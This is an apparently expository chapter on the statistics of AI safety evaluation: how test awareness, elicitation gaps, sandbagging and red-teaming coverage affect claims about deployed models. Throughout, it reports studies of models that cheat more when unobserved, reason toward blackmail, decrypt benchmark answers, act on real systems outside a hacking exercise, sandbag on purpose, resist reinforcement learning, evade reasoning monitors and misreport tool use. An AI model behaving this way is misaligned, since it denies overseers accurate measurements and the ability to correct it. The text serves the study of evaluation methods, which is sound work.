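The simplest way to measure the effect of awareness is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it used only one environment, chosen because both models cheated in it.

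This experiment measures suppression, the factor by which recognition reduces misbehaviour on the same task. For Fable 5.2 that factor was about 5. Suppression differs from λ, which compares recognised tasks with different, unrecognised ones. In the invented case, there were no violations in 4,000 recognised runs, so the 95% upper limit on the recognised rate is 0.075%. The claim fails if the same tasks would have had a rate of 1.75% when the agent thought them real. For that to be true, recognition must have suppressed violations at least 23-fold.

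The claim would still hold with a factor of 5, but there are reasons not to rely on that figure. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the added line, in which case the 34% is too low. The line may also have reminded the model to behave without much changing whether it believed the situation was real. And a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is watching could commit no violations at all in a test, so the factor would have no upper limit.

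Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiments, in which reasoning about evaluation reduced covert misbehaviour, suggested that tests make models look safer than they are. But according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case it described the scenario in its reasoning as "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that the solution was blackmail. Recognition can also lead to cheating on the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

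If recognition makes an agent behave worse, the raw rate can be too high. Suppose the 4,000 recognised runs had contained 200 violations, while the unrecognised runs still had 30. The raw rate would be 2.3%, but the formula doesn't use the violations in recognised runs, so it still gives 0.5% for a λ of 1. Anyone arguing from these data that the deployment rate exceeds 1% would have to show that λ is above 3.5.

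Ignoring the 200 violations is safe only if the agent never mistakes real work for an exercise. Even a test can have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Those counts cannot show whether the model thought the outside systems were part of the exercise. An evaluator should count such violations in full unless there is evidence that they depended on the test setting.

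### Steering a model away from suspicion

Researchers can also change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. A steering vector is a set of numbers that they add to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, to strengthen or weaken some feature. If they could remove only the belief that a situation is a test, rerunning the 4,000 recognised tasks would show how the agent behaves when it thinks the tasks are real.

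*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) tested this on a model trained to behave differently in tests than in deployment. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it used type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always meant a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model used them more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it act as if deployed even when the cue was present. The researchers built the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, so they did not need examples of the behaviour they were trying to uncover.

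This is good evidence that steering can work, but the behaviour was harmless, and the researchers could tell when steering had succeeded because they knew what the deployed model should do. An evaluator who steers a new model has no such answer to check against. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that tried this approach on a frontier model by inhibiting its internal representations of evaluation awareness.

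Researchers typically build a vector from the difference between the model's activations on two sets of examples, such as test transcripts and real ones. Those sets also differ in other ways. Test transcripts may contain more ethical dilemmas, so subtracting the vector might also weaken the model's attention to ethics and produce misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Results may also vary with the choice of examples, layer and strength. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one vector produces 12 violations in the 4,000 recognised tasks and another produces 60. The first implies a λ of 0.6 and the second a λ of 3. Both are below 3.5, but the second is above 2.2, the breakdown value that allows for sampling error.

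Checking which vector stops the model from mentioning tests is not a reliable way to choose between them, because a vector might remove only the mention and leave the belief, which would make λ too low. Steering with a random vector of the same strength is a useful control. If that also produces 60 violations, the steering has probably just damaged the model. Unless the evaluator can verify that a vector changed only the belief, the results from several vectors are better treated as a range of plausible values for λ than as an estimate, and λ could still lie outside that range.

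Anthropic reports in the Sonnet 5 card that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. An effect that is modest across a whole audit could still be large for a rare violation. For example, raising a violation's rate from 0.5% to 1.75% more than triples it but changes the outcome of only one run in 80.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

If the agent recognises fewer runs as tests, λ matters less. AISI tried to make its tests harder to recognise in its 2026 case study, in which four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and invented the tools' replies. Souly and colleagues had found that Petri, an existing program for such tests, often produced unrealistic situations, so they inspected the tools and requests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and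 rebuilt the set-up to imitate it.

They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff's own use of Claude Code and one from the simulation doing similar ordinary work, and asked which was the evaluation. Accuracy was close to chance, and the best result was 62%. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusual. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it did not. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

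Some of the remaining awareness may be harder to detect. When the tested model refused or voiced suspicion, the model running the test could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. Souly and colleagues note that this might select for conversations where the evaluator misses signs of awareness rather than conversations where the tested model is unaware, though they expect the effect to be small with current models.

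They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Human reviewers checked some of the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged, and all the ones they checked were false alarms. Multiplying a rate of zero by λ still gives zero, so the calculation needs an upper limit on the rate instead. Suppose there were 1,000 runs (an invented number) and the model recognised 360 of them as tests, roughly Sonnet 4.5's share. With no sabotage in the other 640, the 95% upper limit on the unrecognised rate is 0.47%. If the rate were at that limit, a claim that the overall sabotage rate is below 1% would fail at a λ of about 4.2, when the recognised tasks would have had a rate of 1.9%. But Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. For such a model, 640 runs that it did not openly question are weak evidence, and no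 particular ceiling on λ is safe.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply.

They compared GPT-5.2's awareness in simulated deployments, in real use and in conventional tests, using three measures.

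| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This factor compares awareness rates, not misbehaviour rates, so it limits the share of runs to which λ applies rather than λ itself. If the model recognises only the runs in which it says so, that share is at most about 0.05%, and even an unlimited λ adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the violation rate. If it recognises every run that a separate copy could identify, the share could be as high as 14%, and an unlimited λ could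 add 14 points. The second measure probably overstates awareness, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it while it works. But the first misses runs that the model recognises without saying so, so the evaluator should calculate both.

Simulation is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

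### What black-box tests cannot rule out

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine whether black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, could ever settle how it behaves when it is not being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that they cannot, under three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on cues associated with testing.
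- Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

No behavioural test can then tell those two models apart. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem is relevant only to the extent that the assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro shows that such a model is at least easy to make. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced one that complied when a prompt explicitly signalled a test and diverged when the prompt did so indirectly.

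In the invented case, two agents could produce the same 10,000 transcripts even though one has a λ of 1 and the other a λ of 200. The second agent would have broken the rules on every task it recognised as a test if it had believed the task was real. Another million runs of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents. Any limit on λ below 200 therefore comes from an assumption or from other evidence, and the evaluator has to state which.

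One possible source is a limit on how well the agent can recognise tests, since an agent that cannot tell tests from real use cannot treat them differently. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any action in tests and in deployment, and I is the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in (in natural units). There is a simpler version for an equal mix of test and real tasks. If the best possible guess from the available cues is right a share p of the time, violation rates can differ by at most 2p − 1.

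This bound is too loose to help with rare violations. An accuracy of 62%, the best result in AISI's comparison on ordinary tasks, would allow a difference of 24 percentage points. To guarantee that a violation rate of 0.5% in tests would rise to no more than 1% in deployment, p would have to be at most 50.25%, and confirming that would take more than 100,000 labelled runs. Measured accuracy might also understate the best possible accuracy, because a model may not use every cue when asked. Near-chance accuracy is encouraging evidence about realism, but it does not give a useful upper bound on λ.

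Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the error can be. Srivastava considers a model that behaves safely except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. If an evaluator draws m test inputs at random, the chance of meeting no trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the transcripts then look just like those of a safe model. Any estimate of the deployment risk must have an average error of at least

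(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for one of the two models, where L is the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but a tenth of real ones, and always cause a violation. After 10,000 tests, the minimum error is still about 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the threshold in the invented case. And λ would not capture this error. The agent might have recognised none of the tests, and its behaviour in the unrecognised runs would simply be a poor guide to inputs that the tests hardly ever included.

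The result is much weaker for evaluators who choose their inputs in response to what they see. Srivastava's general bound for them is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.0002 points in the same example. The proof places the triggers at random, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in testing, and there is little risk to miss. To get a large gap, Srivastava has to assume that whoever controls the deployment inputs holds a secret cryptographic key for making triggers, and that the evaluator cannot compute the function that recognises them. Those assumptions could fit a deliberately planted backdoor, but they are a poor fit for a model that notices ordinary cues, such as an exam-style question or a suspiciously convenient tool, because evaluators can find and remove those cues. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and do not show that typical models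 behave this way.

Srivastava instead proposes using a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations to detect when a trigger is active. The approach is reasonable, but the published correction for the probe's mistakes is right only when triggers make up half of the inputs. If they make up a tenth and the probe is right 80% of the time, a model that always does harm on triggers appears to do harm on only 40% of them. Weighting the flagged and unflagged inputs by their numbers fixes the error. The method also requires a sample of real deployment inputs and a probe whose accuracy is known on the model in question. For evaluation awareness, that accuracy is as hard to establish as the effect of a steering vector.

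### Comparing forecasts with what happened

After release, developers can gather further evidence by comparing the rates they predicted with the rates they observed. In the invented case, the deployment rate would have to be 3.3 times the raw 0.3% to reach 1%. A record of past forecasts shows how common errors of that size are.

Williams and colleagues compiled such a record for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts from simulated deployments generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates, so an error of 3.3 would not be unusual. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main predictions before looking at the real rates. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as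 many. Overall, the simulations were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

These errors combine evaluation awareness with every other difference between test and deployment, so they are not estimates of λ. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to technical mismatches between the simulation and the real product. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that only the environment differed from real use, most of the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A claim about deployment still depends on the total error, and a developer with no other basis for choosing a range can start from its own past errors.

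Outside evaluators can do a weaker version of this with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither version works for very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and there may be no cases from earlier releases to calculate a ratio from.

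## How much hidden capability would overturn a finding of inability?

A developer can check forecasts of misbehaviour against real use after release, but it has to judge dangerous capabilities before release, from tests alone. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, unless answers have leaked, a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking challenge may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too early. The model may also have failed on purpose. A finding of inability therefore depends on how far the model's real ability could exceed its score.

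### The elicitation gap as an odds ratio

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a model and the best it could give. Percentage points are an awkward unit for it, because a model that scores 90% cannot gain another 20 points. The logarithm of the odds of success has no such ceiling. If p is the observed score and p′ the best achievable one, then

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log κ.

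The sensitivity parameter κ is the factor by which better elicitation would multiply the odds of success.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the danger threshold is 60%. The odds of success are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 at the observed score and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at the threshold, so the breakdown value of κ is their ratio, 2.25. To reach the threshold, the model would have to solve a third of the 60 tasks it failed when given better elicitation. Allowing for sampling error lowers the breakdown value to about 1.6, because 40 successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of 48%.

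| Score on 100 tasks | Breakdown value of κ | Breakdown value with the 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 49 |
| 5% | 28.5 | 13 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A score of zero, like a violation rate of zero, has no breakdown value of its own, so the evaluator has to use the upper limit.

### How much do better tools and more computing power add?

Evaluators can judge whether a κ of 2.25 is plausible by looking at how much elicitation has improved other scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, under much looser limits than usual. In each run, the model could use 5 to 30 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, it learned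 whether each answer was right.

The odds multipliers below are a recalculation from the published gains, averaged over runs with and without that feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain from repeated submissions | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 17.3 points | 2.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 14.4 points | 1.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 14.2 points | 1.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 points | 1.5 |
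| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 6.4 points | 1.3 |

Feedback had a large effect on κ that the averages don't show. On Humanity's Last Exam, κ was about 3.0 when the model learned whether its answers were right and 1.6 when it did not. Even 1.6 is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and a real user may not know which answer to pick. The larger figure suits a hacking test, since a hacker can see at once whether an attack worked. It is less suited to a test of laboratory advice, since the person following the advice may wait weeks to find out whether it worked.

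Raising the token budget from the usual level to the largest one added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but less than 1.5 points on each of the other three benchmarks. These gains overlap with those from repeated submissions, so multiplying the two would overstate κ.

Fine-tuning can add abilities that prompts and longer runs do not bring out. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before OpenAI released it for anyone to download and retrain. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding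 errors in laboratory protocols. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not improve scores on the two biology tests where they tried it.

Evaluators should remove refusals before they calculate κ, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Even without refusals, κ varies widely. The new scaffolding that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer-overflow flaws from 5% to 71% multiplied its odds of success by about 47. A κ of 2.25 is therefore well within the range evaluators have seen, and the 40% score is weak evidence of inability unless the original test already used strong elicitation.

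### Gains on the next model

An evaluator who measured a κ of 1.8 on last year's model might apply it to the new one and conclude that 2.25 is out of reach. That conclusion fails if extra effort helps the new model just 25% more than it helped the old one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often benefit more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the largest budget did not show their best performance.

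Some evidence points in the other direction. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolding for weaker ones to use on tasks about other people's beliefs. The gains were large and reliable over 72 runs, but they shrank as the helped model got stronger, because it had fewer correctable errors left. That pattern is most likely on tests a model has nearly mastered, whereas a finding of inability usually concerns a test with plenty of room for improvement.

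Another problem with claims about what "AI" cannot do is that readers apply them to models nobody tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They measured how far each model scored below the best public model at the time of testing, on an index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

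The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Many papers also left out how they elicited the model's performance. Among full texts about models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

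Small weaknesses in a set-up can compound. If each of nine settings preserved 90% of a model's performance and their effects were independent, the model would show only 39% of its full performance. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact. Their audit shows how outdated the studies' evidence is, but they did not rerun any of them, so they cannot say how many of the studies' conclusions are wrong.

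### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, needs separate treatment because gains measured on models that were not sandbagging do not limit κ for a model that was.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple theoretical model to show why an agent might sandbag. A misaligned agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. Evaluators shut it down if its total score reaches a threshold, and otherwise it goes free. The agent's best strategy is to hold back. Under a lenient threshold, it takes its most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then mixes in safer ones. Under a strict threshold, it switches sooner. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that looks for sandbagging in the sequence of scores. However, the switch to safer actions happens because danger accumulates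 from test to test in their model. An agent facing a limit on its average score could hold back evenly from the start.

Language models can be induced to deliberately underperform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in some experiments scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, had another model repeatedly rewrite such a warning to make it more effective. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 98% to 4%, which corresponds to a κ of about 1,000, whereas a plain handwritten warning had left its score unchanged. The effect was usually weaker on harder tasks, where models often reasoned about giving a wrong answer and then gave the right one. The models were small and are now old, and the warnings were designed to produce the effect,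 so the results show how large a deliberate gap can be but not how often one occurs.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect, partly because the evaluator may not know the model's true ability, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection in a contest. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagging model but missed the other, which had learned to imitate a weaker model, and it wrongly suspected all three honest models. One of the honest models was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing.

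With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time during the contest to try this on every test. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it is an unreliable way to prove sandbagging. This matters less for a claim of inability, which fails if one worked example lifts the model over the danger threshold, whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it quickly.

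Training a model on worked examples requires correct answers, which will be harder to obtain as models become more capable than experts. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, but a model can resist it by never trying the approaches that would earn a high score. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to recover the hidden abilities, but training on worked examples recovered them quickly. In both studies the researchers had deliberately made the models underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

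### What replies alone can establish

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines what an evaluator could ever learn from a model's replies. The theory describes each agent by a partition, which groups all possible inputs into classes so that the agent cannot tell apart inputs in the same class. It assumes that an agent's reply depends only on the input's class.

In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. The evaluator looks only at the final answer and so sees ten classes. A model that reads both parts can ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as a model that reads only the answer would, in which case the evaluator cannot distinguish the two. But a model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to both, so it fails at least one of them if the evaluator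 tries both.

More generally, suppose every class of the model's partition lies inside one of the evaluator's classes. The model can then work out which class the evaluator sees and reply on that basis alone. Passing the evaluator's tests can therefore show that a model draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it doesn't limit how many more the model draws. Similarly, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can reproduce the weaker model's replies exactly. If it does, no evaluator who sees only replies can tell the two models apart, however hard the questions are.

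The theory relies on the strong assumptions that the agent carries no memory from one test to the next and that its classes have sharp boundaries. A missing distinction is certain to show only if the evaluator tests both of the inputs that the model confuses. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but to produce it, a real model would have to know how the weaker one behaves and be able to compute its replies. The contest that Taylor and colleagues ran suggests that a good approximation is feasible with deliberate training, but it doesn't show that a model could manage it unaided. The bound also concerns only distinctions, which are necessary for competence but don't guarantee it, since a program that can only copy its input still distinguishes every input.

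For the model that solved 40% of the hacking tasks, the identified set without further assumptions runs from 40% to 100%. An upper limit below 100% requires assuming that the model was trying, or at least not holding back by more than some amount κ. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone must assume the model's cooperation.

Evaluators can look for evidence of cooperation elsewhere. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites tests of stealth and situational awareness, which aim to show that a model could not conceal an ability if it tried. These tests also produce findings of inability, so a model that was good at concealment could fail them on purpose. Changing the model is more promising, because the theorem covers only a fixed model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse,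 but it significantly raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored the full abilities of three small models by altering their internal activity at a single layer.

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, though the model controls it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a monitor missed 2% to 6% of successful sandbagging when the models did not know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they did. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are harder for the model to influence, but according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), their accuracy varies between models and they generalise poorly to other kinds of deception.

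### A safety margin, or no claim of inability?

One response is to set a warning threshold below the danger threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers measuring this buffer in months or computing power, then choosing which test results would show that a model is still that far from the danger threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting thresholds when designing the test and also testing abilities within a margin of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the margin to account for gaps and limitations in earlier evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

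A developer can use κ to derive the margin from elicitation experiments. If the danger threshold is 60% and the developer allows for a κ of 3, the highest acceptable score is 33%. Allowance for sampling error lowers that limit to 25 solved tasks out of 100. If the developer allows for a κ of 47, as with GPT-4 Turbo, the model must fail all 100.

The choice of κ should reflect what attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one company with promising to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about, but notes that the company doesn't specify those resources. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a κ of 3 is cautious. No margin is safe against a model that sandbags, since it can score as low as necessary to hide its capability.

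The alternative is to stop claiming inability, treat the model as capable and rely on other evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that policymakers should supplement capability thresholds with evidence about a model's behaviour, its developer's governance and whether outsiders can check the developer's claims. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues relied partly on a comparison with other downloadable models. On most of the biology benchmarks, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Such a comparison can support a release even if the scores understate what the models can do, provided that elicitation was equally good for every model. But Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, which probably made the other models look weaker and the added risk from gpt-oss look larger.

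A developer that gives up inability claims has to rely on safeguards and access restrictions, which burden legitimate users, and claims that safeguards work depend on their own assumptions. Relying on a margin is reasonable when a model scores far below the threshold after fine-tuning on worked examples and shows no sign of sandbagging. If the model scores 40% against a threshold of 60%, the developer would do better to assume that it has the ability.

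### From a benchmark score to real-world harm

The analysis so far assumes that danger begins at a benchmark score of 60%, but nobody knows exactly where it begins. A second sensitivity parameter, τ, accounts for this uncertainty. It is the odds of success at the assumed threshold divided by the odds at the score where danger really begins. If danger begins at 50%, τ is 1.5, and a κ of 1.5 is enough to overturn the conclusion. In general, the conclusion fails when κ × τ reaches 2.25.

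Biology illustrates how uncertain τ can be. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence that AI increases biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other computer-based tests, trials of real laboratory work, and actual incidents. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun on each new model, while a large enough trial costs millions.

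SecureBio says poor benchmark performance is useful for ruling out danger, but warns that "rule-outs are only as good as the elicitation behind them". It also says the link between benchmark scores and potential harm is poorly understood. A model might answer textbook questions well and still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment, in which case danger begins above the assumed threshold and τ is below 1. Or usefulness might jump at a certain level, as it did with coding agents, and if that level is lower than evaluators assumed, τ is above 1. Because a false reassurance could be catastrophic, a developer should give more weight to values of τ above 1.

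SecureBio suggests estimating the link by looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers would record the steps where a model failed to help trial participants, find or write benchmark tasks on those steps, and check whether models that do better on the tasks also help people more. This requires reasonably precise trial results for several models. The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues pooled several models and could not establish whether they helped at all, so it can't yet be used to relate benchmark scores to uplift.

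## What does red-teaming show about attacks nobody tried?

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get a model to help with chemical weapons, and none succeeds (an invented result). The developer wants to claim that fewer than 1% of real attacks would succeed. If each attempt independently had a probability p of success, the chance of no successes in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is

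p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all 3,000 attempts fail, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate, a tenth of the rate the developer needs to rule out. But the limit applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the 3,000, and only if those were independent.

### Attempts that resemble one another

Red teams often produce prompts in bulk by filling in templates. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the rest, so the later versions add little information. The correction, which Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, has the same form as the one for judges with correlated errors. It divides the number of prompts by

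1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 prompts came from 120 templates and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The prompts then count as about 880 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a model in which the success rate varies between templates, which gives about 0.2% on recalculation. If ρ is 1, only the 120 templates count, and the limit is 2.5%.

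A run without any successes contains no information about ρ, because every template gave the same result. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other tests or treat it as a sensitivity parameter.

Results also depend on who does the testing. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its public red-teaming competitions, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who made 1,260 attempts would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some of the others probably made few attempts, but skill probably varies a great deal too. If a developer had picked three participants at random, there would have been a 40% chance that none of them had broken a model.

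### Strategies outside the test

Real attackers will also try things that the red team did not. Let π be the share of real attacks that use untried strategies, and q the success rate of those attacks. Then

overall success rate = (1 − π) × 0.1% + π × q,

using the upper limit for the strategies that the red team did try. If π is 5%, the overall rate reaches 1% when q is about 18%.

| Share of attacks using untried strategies (π) | Breakdown value of q for the 1% claim |
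|---|---|
| 0.5% | None: the claim holds even if they all succeed |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 1% |

More attempts with the same strategies would barely change these numbers. Even if the 0.1% fell to zero, the breakdown value for a π of 5% would rise only to 20%. Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a clean result places no upper limit on harm in deployment, since all the harm could come from prompts the test hardly ever includes.

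One way to choose a value for π is Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953 that estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a category nobody has seen yet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to the conditions that a machine-learning system meets in deployment. Suppose a company has records of 2,000 real attacks on an earlier product, and 100 of them each used a strategy that appears only once. The estimate is 100/2,000, so about 5% of further attacks would use a strategy missing from the records. If the red team has tested every recorded strategy, 5% is a reasonable starting value for π. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides attacks into strategies, because narrower categories produce more that appear only once.

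The method also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when people choose their attacks. Someone who finds an untried strategy that works will keep using it and may tell others, so π tends to grow when q is high. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks on one model also work on others. A red team can therefore reduce π with little effort by trying attacks that recently worked on other models.

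Little public data exists to check either parameter. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

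### Attackers who keep trying

A 0.1% success rate per attempt may sound low, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. The estimand for a persistent attacker is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which is 63% for p = 0.1% and k = 1,000. The table applies the formula to the invented limit and to three rates from Gray Swan's tracker.

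| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%: the invented upper limit | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3%: GPT-6.1 Terra, hardest to break in the November 2026 competition | 3% | 26% | 95% |
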